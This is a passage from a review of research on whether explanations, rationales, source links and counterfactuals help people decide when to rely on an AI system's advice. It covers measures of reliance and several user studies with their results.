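*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used the second and fourth of these to separate responses to right and wrong advice. If a question has only two possible answers, error recovery is 100% minus overreliance. With more options, a person can reject the model's wrong answer but choose another wrong one.

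All of these measures count a person as accepting advice even if she would have given the same answer anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore asked participants for an answer before showing them the model's, and counted only the cases where one was right and the other wrong:

relative AI reliance = switches to the model's right answer / cases where only the model was right at first

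relative self-reliance = right answers that people keep / cases where only the person was right at first

Both measures would be 1 for someone who always knew whether to trust their own answer or the model's. A cruder measure, the *switch fraction*, is the share of all initial disagreements in which people switch to the model's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports all three measures.

*Appropriate reliance* means accepting a model's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Since nobody does this perfectly, Schemmer and colleagues needed a threshold, and they chose a human-AI team that beats both of its members:

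accuracy of person with model > max(accuracy of person alone, accuracy of model alone)

Other researchers define appropriate reliance differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured it and found three competing views.

### An explanation that only persuades

Suppose participants judge whether 100 patients are at high or low risk, and the model is right about 70 of them. At first, the participants and the model are both right in 42 cases and both wrong in 18. Only the model is right in 28 cases, and only the participants are right in 12. The participants' own accuracy is therefore 54%.

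When participants disagree with the model, they switch to its answer a quarter of the time if they see no explanation, but half the time if they see one, whether or not the model is right.

| Measure | Without explanation | With explanation | The explanation seems to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 58% | 62% | help |
| Agreement with right answers | 70% (49 of 70) | 80% (56 of 70) | help |
| Overreliance | 70% (21 of 30) | 80% (24 of 30) | harm |
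| Error recovery | 30% (9 of 30) | 20% (6 of 30) | harm |
| Relative AI reliance | 25% (7 of 28) | 50% (14 of 28) | help |
| Relative self-reliance | 75% (9 of 12) | 50% (6 of 12) | harm |
| Switch fraction | 25% (10 of 40) | 50% (20 of 40) | raise reliance |
| Agreement with right answers minus overreliance | 0 points | 0 points | do nothing |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 30% (21 of 70) | 30% (24 of 80) | do nothing |
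| Team beats both members | no | no | do nothing |

The explanation does not make the participants better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their accuracy rises only because the model is right more often than they are, and they would reach 70% by accepting every answer. If the model were right in 50 cases and they accepted its answers at the same rates, their accuracy would be 50% with or without the explanation. If it were right in 30, the explanation would lower their accuracy from 42% to 38%. A researcher can therefore make the same explanation look helpful, useless or harmful by choosing how often the model is right.

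Similarly, in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the study's score for appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance, compared with explanations that highlighted important features. Reporting only one of these two measures would have left out the opposite effect on the other.

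In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews, with or without highlights on the words that had influenced the model. The highlights raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance went from 72% to 69%, a drop that could easily be chance. Schemmer and colleagues concluded that people had not simply followed the model more often. But each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so the experiment can't rule out a real loss of self-reliance. People and the model together also did not do significantly better than people alone.

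### Two founding studies

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first prediction experiments designed to isolate the effect of explanations. They tested 32 students on two small neural networks, one that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

In one version of the test, students studied 16 examples with the network's answers and then predicted its answers to new inputs. They then reviewed the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the other version, which tested counterfactual simulatability, students predicted the network's answers to edited inputs, first without explanations and then with them. The network had answered about half of the original inputs correctly, so students couldn't succeed by always giving the correct label.

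The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". The table combines both versions of the test. Before seeing the explanations, students correctly predicted 63% of the system's answers on reviews and 71% on incomes.

| Explanation | Reviews: change in accuracy (points) | Reviews: rating | Incomes: change in accuracy (points) | Incomes: rating |
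|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for important features (LIME) | +1.0 | 4.8 | +11.3 | 5.4 |
| A rule that usually gives the same answer (Anchor) | +1.7 | 3.9 | +5.0 | 5.0 |
| A similar known case | +3.7 | 4.5 | +1.7 | 4.2 |
| Step-by-step edits that flip the answer | −1.9 | 3.9 | +5.3 | 4.6 |
| All four together | +3.8 | 4.5 | +0.3 | 5.1 |

Only feature weights on the income data produced a statistically reliable gain. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by test version instead, the similar cases produced a reliable gain of 9.5 points on the version with edited inputs. Two of the 20 comparisons were therefore reliable, and chance alone would produce about one if no explanation worked. The margins of error were around 9 to 13 points, so the study could easily have missed moderate benefits.

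The combined explanation was among the best rated on both tasks, but it barely improved students' predictions on the income task. Hase and Bansal also tested whether students predicted better after reading explanations they rated highly. On reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. There may be a small link, but ratings were clearly a poor guide to whether an explanation helped.

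The other founding study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), tested decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed that explanations had seemed to help in earlier experiments only where the AI system was more accurate than the people. In one of those experiments, people spotted fake reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with help, but the system alone reached 87%.

The study therefore used questions on which people and the system were about equally accurate. The 1,626 participants judged beer or book reviews, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw only the system's answer and its confidence. Others also saw explanations, which were highlighted words for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions.

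On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the system 84%. Together they reached 89% without explanations and 88% with highlights supporting the system's answer. On all three tasks, the teams were more accurate than either the person or the system alone, but no explanation improved accuracy significantly over showing only the system's confidence. For the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the system's answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as in the worked example.

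Book reviews were an exception, where explaining the answer raised accuracy by 5% when the system was wrong. Most people could spot the system's mistakes on those reviews unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that they learned to rely on it less. On beer reviews, explanations selected by an expert led to no more correct decisions than automatic ones, although more participants found them useful (53% compared with 38%).

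### Design choices that decide the result

Buçinca and colleagues' decision task shows why a study needs a group that sees the AI's advice without an explanation. People with no AI advice were right 46% of the time, those with advice alone 68%, and those with advice and explanations 74%. Without the advice-only group, the explanations would have appeared to add 28 percentage points rather than 6.

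Even this control doesn't show that the content of an explanation matters. In an experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library's copy machine to let her go first with a few pages. When she gave no reason, 60% agreed, compared with 94% when she said she was in a rush and 93% when she said "because I have to make copies". *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) builds on this idea with the *placebo explanation*, which has the form of a reason but gives no information.

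In one study, 30 people used a diet app to choose meals for their mother. The app recommended a salad for lunch, although the mother disliked salad. Ten people read placebo explanations, such as that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Four of them chose the salad, as did four of the ten who read real explanations. None of the ten who got no explanation chose it. Reported trust was also similar for placebo and real explanations, though the groups were tiny.

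Placebo explanations don't always work as well as real ones. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), placebos satisfied people about as much as useful explanations did, but people who received placebos scored lower on puzzles. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues used plausible but unfaithful explanations as placebos in a task about Eurovision songs, and fewer people followed the AI when given one. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used genuine explanations of different cases as placebos. Placebo controls remain rare, according to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025).

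Researchers must also decide whether each participant sees one condition or several. Hase and Bansal compared each student with themselves, so differences in ability canceled out. But the students had seen the material twice by the second round, so practice may account for some of the gains. Cohen and colleagues had 27 people answer visual puzzles before seeing the model's answer, after seeing it, and again after an explanation. This separates the effect of the answer from the effect of the explanation, but the explanation always comes last. Using a separate group for each condition avoids practice effects but needs many more people.

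Asking people for an initial answer can change their behavior. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people decided best when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. A study that asks for initial answers to measure relative self-reliance may therefore find less overreliance than would occur in a clinic where the model's answer is already on the screen.

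The model's accuracy in a study is often far below its real accuracy. Schemmer and colleagues' model was right on 86% of reviews, but they selected equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so participants saw it get only half right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) did the same, because even people who accept every answer would do well with a nearly perfect model. This gives researchers enough errors to study, but people may behave differently with a model that seldom fails. One of Bansal and colleagues' participants stopped taking the system's advice after two wrong answers.

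Palod and colleagues also wanted participants who couldn't check the answers. They gave high school graduates problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, reasoning that people who can solve a problem don't need the explanation. The results therefore apply best to people who can't check an answer themselves, such as a patient who asks a chatbot about his heart. His doctor can compare the explanation with his records and her own training, so it might help her find an error that he would miss.

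Payment affects how much effort people put in. Bansal and colleagues paid a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy on the reviews. The system was right 84% of the time, so nobody could earn the bonus by copying it. Palod and colleagues paid 25 cents for each correct judgment. Neither incentive resembles the pressures on a busy doctor, and few studies have tested such professionals. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used novices.

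Many groups are also too small to reveal modest effects. Palod and colleagues had 25 people per condition, each judging eight answers, for about 200 judgments per condition. Even if these were all independent, two groups would have to differ by about 10 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. For overreliance, which is measured only on the roughly 100 judgments of wrong answers, they would have to differ by about 14 points.

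### Measuring reliance on language models

These differences in design may help explain why the findings are so mixed. Raees and Papangelis counted seven studies in which an intervention, such as an explanation, improved appropriate reliance, five in which the intervention worsened it, and six with no clear effect. They also warn against measuring trust as a substitute for behavior. In one experiment in Sun's thesis, the correlation between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice was only 0.43.

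Conversations with language models are harder to score. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual measures assume one piece of advice, one decision and a known correct answer. The doctor might instead ask a model several questions, accept its reading of a blood test, reject its diagnosis and copy two sentences into her notes. This can't be recorded as a single acceptance or rejection. The model may also have influenced her first answer, so there may be no independent judgment to compare with her final one.

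Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking what people adopt at each turn of a conversation and measuring how much of the model's text remains in their final draft. Researchers could also plant errors and record whether people check them. When no answer is clearly correct, Ibrahim and colleagues would count it as overreliance if someone relied on the model and didn't get the result they wanted. This would let researchers study advice about careers or relationships, but it doesn't distinguish bad judgment from bad luck. For example, a doctor who followed sound advice would count as overreliant if her patient had a heart attack anyway.

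## Do rationales help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

A rationale may help the heart patient's doctor tell which of the model's answers are right, or it may only make her more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. If it helps her tell them apart, the gap between the share of right answers she accepts and the share of wrong answers she accepts should grow.

### Explanations that raise acceptance of every answer

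Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. With each question, participants saw an answer from "Theta", an imaginary language model. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and participants were not told which. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and the researchers told it which answer to defend.

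| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | −11 | 45% |
| With explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 | 48% |
| With sources | 73% | 68% | +5 | 53% |
| With both | 80% | 77% | +3 | 52% |

Averaged over responses with and without sources, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by about 9 points and of wrong answers by about 7, so the gap between the two hardly changed. Participants also thought explanations justified wrong answers about as well as right ones. On a seven-point scale for how well a response justified its answer, responses with an explanation but no sources scored 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. About two thirds of participants wanted to ask Theta a follow-up question when its response had no explanation or sources, but only 28% did when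 it had an explanation.

The negative gaps come from the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues wanted participants to need Theta's help, so they kept only questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. For example, most of the pilot group thought that the platypus is the only mammal that doesn't give birth to live young, although echidnas lay eggs too. When Theta made the same mistake, participants may have agreed because they already believed it. This affects how often they accepted wrong answers overall, but it should not affect the comparison between types of response, because the researchers assigned those to the questions at random.

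More persuasive explanations do not seem to help either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether students had passed a course or whether people earned more than a certain amount. Each participant made 20 predictions. For each one, they saw a short table of facts about a person beside GPT-4o's prediction, and afterwards they learned whether they had been right. A quarter got no explanation, and the rest read one written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

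Accuracy did not differ measurably between the four groups. Each group made about 1,600 decisions, so the experiment would probably have detected a difference of 5 percentage points. Explanations did raise acceptance, most clearly when they were neutral. Acceptance tapered off when explanations were extremely persuasive, although Marusich and colleagues had expected it to climb with persuasiveness. The extreme explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off.

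Marusich and colleagues looked at right and wrong predictions separately and found that much of the extra acceptance was of wrong ones, although GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time. People who saw only the prediction seemed better at spotting errors. The researchers had not planned this analysis and reported no statistical test of it, so it needs repeating. A smaller share of people were more accurate than the model after reading persuasive explanations (23% and 24%) than after seeing the prediction alone (30%) or a neutral explanation (31%), but this difference could be due to chance.

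### Links to sources and visible contradictions

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources had a different effect from explanations. When answers had no explanation, adding links to sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10. The links were real and mostly led to accurate, relevant pages, so a participant who followed them could usually find the right answer.

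Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and participants opened one in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who ignored the links and 20% when there were no links. These figures may overstate the benefit of opening links, because people who choose to check are probably more careful anyway. Participants also spent longer on a question when they opened a link (2.1 minutes) than when they ignored the links (1.1 minutes).

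People were also more cautious when an explanation contradicted itself. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to do so. The one about Brazil answered "yes" but gave the country's population as 213 million out of 430 million for the continent, about half. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, 83% of those with consistent ones, and 73% with no explanation. Because the contradictions were unplanned and occurred in only three questions, something else about those questions may explain part of the difference. The contradictions also helped surprisingly little, even though anyone who compared the two population figures could see that the Brazil answer was wrong.

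Kim and colleagues had previously watched 16 people use ChatGPT freely to answer questions. In this first round, they accepted 33 of ChatGPT's 34 right answers and 9 of its 13 wrong ones. They then tried again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT that it was mistaken, and changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases. Over both rounds, participants answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and in 7 of those cases they had checked sources.

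### Arguments for and against

If a one-sided explanation persuades people of wrong answers, also showing them the case for the other side might counter this. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with GPT-3.5 in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 crowd workers to each judge whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims, based on Wikipedia, to be as misleading as possible.

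The researchers divided the workers into five groups of 16. The first group saw only the claims, and the second also saw ten passages from Wikipedia. The third read GPT-3.5's verdict and explanation. The fourth read two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false, without a verdict. The fifth saw the passages and the explanation the third group read. GPT-3.5's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often each group judged correctly.

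| What people saw | Correct when GPT-3.5's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

People who read a one-sided explanation accepted 65% of GPT-3.5's wrong verdicts. Explanations for both sides removed this effect, but people then did worse on the claims GPT-3.5 had judged correctly. Part of that loss may have occurred because they weren't shown the verdict and so couldn't follow it. No group saw the verdict without an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much of the 65% was due to the explanation.

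Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. Let a be the model's accuracy, and suppose that people would judge right and wrong verdicts as well as they did here whatever a was. One-sided explanations then lead to more correct decisions if

0.87a + 0.35(1 − a) > 0.73a + 0.56(1 − a)

This holds when a is above 0.60. At GPT-3.5's accuracy of 78%, the group with explanations for both sides would judge about 69% of claims correctly, while Si and colleagues measured 74% for the group with one-sided explanations. A fact-checker might still prefer to see both sides if publishing a false claim is much worse than leaving out a true one.

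*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) likewise objects that the usual measures count it as overreliance when someone follows a nearly perfect system and it happens to be wrong.

Showing people arguments for both sides also helped partly because GPT-3.5 was bad at defending falsehoods. In 27% of the reasons people gave for their judgments, they mentioned that both explanations reached the same conclusion, even though the researchers had asked GPT-3.5 to argue opposite sides. People had trouble when the model did defend a falsehood well. For example, one false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager. The explanation in favor repeated that he ranks third, while the one against put him fifth, so a reader who knew nothing about baseball could not tell which was right. A newer model would probably produce fewer of the giveaways that helped people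 in 2023.

### Both sides of an exam answer

Palod and colleagues tested newer models on problems from the Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a chain of thought before answering each problem. One group of participants saw only its answer, a second saw the answer and the full chain of thought, and a third saw a summary of the chain of thought by GPT-4o mini. The last two groups read post-hoc rationales from DeepSeek-V3. One group's rationales argued for the answer, and the other's argued both for and against it. Half of the answers were wrong.

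The table includes the measure that Palod and colleagues call *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 6 | 47% |
| Chain of thought | 75% | 54% | 21 | 42% |
| Summary of it | 66% | 51% | 15 | 44% |
| One-sided rationale | 74% | 58% | 16 | 44% |
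| Two-sided rationale | 68% | 47% | 21 | 41% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided rationales increase false trust. But by their own definition, false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer. They suggest that these participants knew too little to judge an answer on its own. If so, the explanations gave the other groups useful information, which contradicts the claim that the explanations were "persuasive but not informative".

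Two-sided rationales and summaries both made people accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did, although the paper says that only two-sided rationales did. The full chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, which produced the same gap between the two as the two-sided rationale did.

People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they read arguments for both sides, which fits the result from GPT-3.5, but the evidence is weak. Their rate was 7 points lower than the answer-only group's and 11 points lower than the one-sided group's. With groups this small, such differences could easily be chance, and Palod and colleagues report no statistical tests. The clearest change was that people accepted more right answers when they read chains of thought or one-sided rationales, and even that increase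 is close to the limit of what chance could produce.

The calculation for GPT-3.5 gives a similar result. One-sided rationales would lead to more correct decisions than two-sided ones if the model were right more than about 64% of the time, and full chains of thought would too if it were right about half the time or more. Someone using a model that is rarely wrong therefore has less reason to ask for arguments against its answers, unless errors would be especially harmful.

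An argument against an answer may also be of little use to a reader. For an integral that DeepSeek-R1 had solved correctly, the argument against the solution was a list of mistakes that someone *might* make, such as getting a sign wrong, with no claim that the solution contained any of them. A reader who can't do the integral learns from such a list only that there are several ways to get the problem wrong.

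Participants also seemed to rely heavily on their own sense of understanding, though it was only a slight sign that an answer was right. Palod and colleagues asked whether each explanation had helped them see how the model reached its answer. People accepted 87% of the answers when they said a chain of thought had helped, and 36% when they said it hadn't. About 55% of the answers in the first group and 44% in the second were right, as calculated from the study's figures.

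### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Cohen and colleagues found no benefit from rationales on one task and a large benefit on another. The first task used puzzles in which a person has to work out which picture completes a grid of shapes. In the experiment that showed 27 people the model's answer and its explanation in separate steps, the average results were:

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) |
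|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the model's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing the answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanation was either a written rationale or an image that highlighted the important areas. It made people more confident but not more accurate, whether the model was right or wrong. Seeing the model's answer did improve accuracy, but only modestly. Cohen and colleagues had told participants that the model was right about 76% of the time, so people could have expected to do much better by following it every time.

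A second experiment divided 100 people into five groups. Those who worked alone solved 25% of the puzzles. Those who saw the model's answer, with or without further information, solved between 54% and 61%, and the differences between these groups could be due to chance. People who also read a rationale accepted 84% of the model's right answers but corrected only 16% of its wrong ones. Another group, which saw the probability the model gave each option, corrected 38% of the wrong answers.

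Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate this last group would have been if software had accepted the model's answer whenever its top option was more than 10 percentage points ahead of the next, and otherwise kept the person's answer. Accuracy would have risen from 61% to 70%, so people were not making full use of the probabilities they were shown.

The second task used logic questions from the American law school admission test, with answers from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose ten questions, six of which the model had answered correctly, and divided 80 people into four groups.

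| What people saw | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and model's rationale | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

People who saw the model's rationales accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group whose accuracy was well above the 60% they would have reached by accepting every answer. Each group judged 80 wrong answers in total, and rationales raised the number corrected from 22 to 38, which still left more than half uncorrected.

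The improvement in accuracy was statistically reliable. The result for corrections alone is less certain, because Cohen and colleagues report the same test result for both, and one of the two is probably a copying error. The study also had no group that worked without the model. People who saw only the model's answer did worse than the model itself, so they probably would not have reached 72.5% unaided.

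Bansal and colleagues had used questions from the same test and found that explanations gave no significant benefit over showing the model's confidence. One difference is that Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write one or two sentences about each of the four options, describing how the option related to the argument in the question. A reader could compare the four rationales and might notice that the case for the model's choice was weaker than the case for another option.

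Rationales may have helped with the logic questions and not the picture puzzles for reasons other than the difference between language and pictures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote the puzzle rationales, had solved only 10 of 16 puzzles in an earlier check. For some puzzles, the researchers had to tell it how many shapes there were because it couldn't count them reliably. A more recent model wrote the rationales for the logic questions, and these covered every option. The probabilities shown also differed, since ChatGPT often gave wrong answers very high probabilities. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate these causes. All the participants were university students in science and engineering, who may be unusually good at following an argument.

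### When the evidence is on the screen

A doctor reading a rationale usually has the patient's record at hand. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied a similar situation in fact-checking in *Show me the evidence*. They showed 208 people eight claims, each with a verdict from Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, and the model's certainty as a percentage. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could click to open the two documents the model had used. They had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

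One group also read a *verdict explanation*, which gave reasons for the model's answer. Another read an *uncertainty explanation*, which described how agreement and conflict in the documents affected the model's certainty. The researchers generated the uncertainty explanations with CLUE, the method based on linked phrases, and edited them lightly. The third group saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage.

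| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Gap (points) | Documents opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 39 | 55% |
| Verdict | 76% | 39% | 37 | 57% |
| None | 73% | 36% | 37 | 83% |

(The last column shows the share of people who opened every document.)

None of the differences in how often people used the verdicts was statistically reliable. Warren and colleagues expected uncertainty explanations to make people more careful. The use of wrong verdicts differed by 7 points in that direction, but this could be chance. People rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than no explanation, although neither improved their decisions.

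One of the uncertainty explanations shows why some readers found them confusing. It concerned the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. A document said that a professor had *not* claimed this. The explanation first cited that whole sentence as evidence against the claim, then cited part of it, without the "not", as evidence for the claim.

Warren and colleagues' participants relied on wrong verdicts much less than Kim and colleagues' participants accepted wrong answers. Warren and colleagues credit the easy access to evidence. All but 3 of their 208 participants opened at least one document, while most of Kim and colleagues' participants, who had to leave the page to check a source, never opened a link.

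Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped. The claims and the choice were also different. Anyone unsure could ask for more research without deciding that the verdict was wrong. A low rate of using wrong verdicts may therefore reflect caution as well as skill, although the gap of nearly 40 points shows that people were not just being cautious.

In an early version of the study, Warren and colleagues asked people to judge whether the claims were true, with no time limit. The evidence was useful enough that the first three participants often read the documents and ignored the model's output. The researchers then changed the question and added the time limit so that people would pay attention to the model.

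People seem to have used the explanations partly as a substitute for reading. Those who had one opened fewer documents, and those who reported more trust in the system relied more on the explanations and less on the evidence. This did no measurable harm on these eight claims, but it could do more harm if an explanation quotes a document misleadingly and the reader doesn't open it.

### Does it matter whether people can verify the answer?

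Fok and Weld argue that rationales help in some experiments and not in others because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person check whether the answer is correct. They give the example of a maze. If a model says only that there is a way out, a person has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If the model also draws the route, she can follow it and see at once whether it crosses a wall.

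On this view, it hardly matters whether the explanation is faithful, because the line would be just as easy to check no matter how the model found the route.

Fok and Weld listed 29 experiments and judged that the explanations in five of them let people verify the system's answers. In all five, people working with the system did better than either did alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people also did better than either alone when they saw just the system's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known, and some of their classifications are open to dispute. For example, two of the experiments used questions about long texts, but Fok and Weld classified only one of them as allowing verification.

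The later results are a fairer test of whether explanations help when people can use them to check an answer, and several fit that idea. The explanations in Kim and colleagues' study stated facts that participants could not check without another source, and they increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Links let people check, as did explanations that contained two incompatible numbers. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, no explanation could have shown for certain which answer was right, because a student's age, family and study habits don't determine whether the student passes.

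The logic questions match a more specific prediction by Fok and Weld. They imagined a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the exit with the shortest route. Drawing the route to one exit doesn't show that the others are farther away, so they predicted that people would benefit from seeing the shortest route to each exit. ChatGPT's comments on all four options are similar to showing all three routes, and the question contained everything people needed to judge those comments. By contrast, Fok and Weld had classified Bansal and colleagues' explanations of logic questions as not letting people verify the answer.

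Other results are harder to explain. Si and colleagues' last group had both the explanation and the Wikipedia passages, which should have made checking easy. People took about 2.7 minutes per claim, longer than with the passages alone, so they probably did read the passages. Yet when GPT-3.5 was wrong, they judged correctly only 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who saw just the passages. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the explanation helped them check. The passages lacked some of the necessary evidence for 18.5% of the claims, and GPT-3.5 was wrong more often on those, so people sometimes lacked the evidence to catch its mistakes.

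Another difficulty is that participants corrected very few of the model's errors on the visual puzzles, even though each rationale states a rule, such as how the shapes change from one picture to the next, that anyone can compare with the grid. Cohen and colleagues suggest that turning words back into shapes takes a lot of mental effort. Fok and Weld can accommodate this because they treat verification as a matter of degree and consider the effort it takes. They also allow that the person's knowledge matters, which would explain why step-by-step solutions to exam problems did not help high school graduates catch more errors.

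With so many allowances, the hypothesis could be made to fit any result after the fact. When an explanation fails, one can always say that it was too hard to check. One could also say that checking was easy without it. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the explanations pointed to specific passages in documents that people could open, which seems ideal for verification. They didn't help, but one could reply that the documents were short enough to check without guidance.

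Researchers could avoid this problem by measuring how easy an explanation is to verify before testing whether it helps. They could give one group answers with explanations, instruct them to check each answer as thoroughly as they can, and record how long they take and how often they reach the right conclusion. The hypothesis would then predict which explanations improve the decisions of a second group working under ordinary conditions. If the first group caught errors that the second group missed, the obstacle would be that people don't check, and making explanations easier to verify would not be enough.

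## Do counterfactual explanations help people?

Researchers have proposed hundreds of methods for generating counterfactual explanations but have tested few of them on people. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 117 papers covering 100 methods. Only 36 of the papers (31%) reported a user study. In 25 papers (21% of the total), the study tested a specific method, and in seven it compared one method with another. By 2025 there were more than 350 methods, according to *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025).

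Without user studies, researchers choose between methods by formal measures such as the distance between the original input and the changed one. Keane and colleagues found no evidence that people consider closer counterfactuals more plausible. For example, a house with 2.312 rooms is very close to a house with 2 rooms, but no house has 2.312 rooms.

Most existing user studies used simple classifiers, not language models. These classifiers make decisions from a table of facts, such as a person's age and income.

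### Predicting an app's decisions

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested explanations of a simulated app called SafeLimit. The app uses a standard formula to decide whether someone has drunk too much to drive legally. It uses five facts about the person: their weight, their gender, how much they drank, over how long, and whether their stomach was full.

The 127 participants first guessed the app's decision for 40 people. After each guess, they saw the right answer in one of three forms. For example, the control group read only "John is over the limit". A second group read a causal explanation, "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units". The third group read the counterfactual explanation that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. All three groups then predicted the app's decisions for 40 new people, without feedback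 or explanations. Finally, they answered questionnaires about their satisfaction and trust.

| Text | Correct predictions, both rounds | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Decision only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Counterfactuals led to reliably better predictions than the decision alone, but the difference was small, fewer than four extra correct answers out of 80. Predictions with causal explanations did not differ reliably from those with counterfactuals or with the decision alone.

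People were clearly more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, and trusted the app more, although the two led to similar accuracy. But neither kind of explanation was rated reliably higher or lower than the decision alone. Warren and colleagues suggest that people disliked the causal explanations because these told them nothing new. Participants could already see that John had drunk 4 units, while the counterfactual told them what amount would have changed the decision.

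People also found some facts easier to use than others. In the second round, they got better at predictions about gender and stomach fullness, which have only two values, but not at those about weight, drinking time or the amount of alcohol. This happened in all three groups, so it probably came from practice rather than from the explanations. The difference still matters for counterfactuals, because many of them change a number. Warren and colleagues suggest that people might understand advice to move a credit score from "bad" to "good" more easily than advice to raise it from 3.4 to 4.6. The heart patient's doctor might find "normal blood pressure" easier to use than "110", though it would tell her less about the decision boundary.

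### Making one's own decisions

*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) extended this work in four experiments. The experiments used SafeLimit and an invented app, ChemSafe, which decides whether a chemical is safe to handle. ChemSafe had the same numbers and logic as SafeLimit but used unfamiliar names, such as units of pH instead of units of alcohol. Participants rated the helpfulness of explanations for 16 decisions, then judged 16 new cases without help.

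In two of the experiments, participants predicted the app's decision. In the other two, they imagined that the facts described their own situation and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. The researchers also varied whether the app was always right or always wrong. The table shows how often participants' answers matched the app's.

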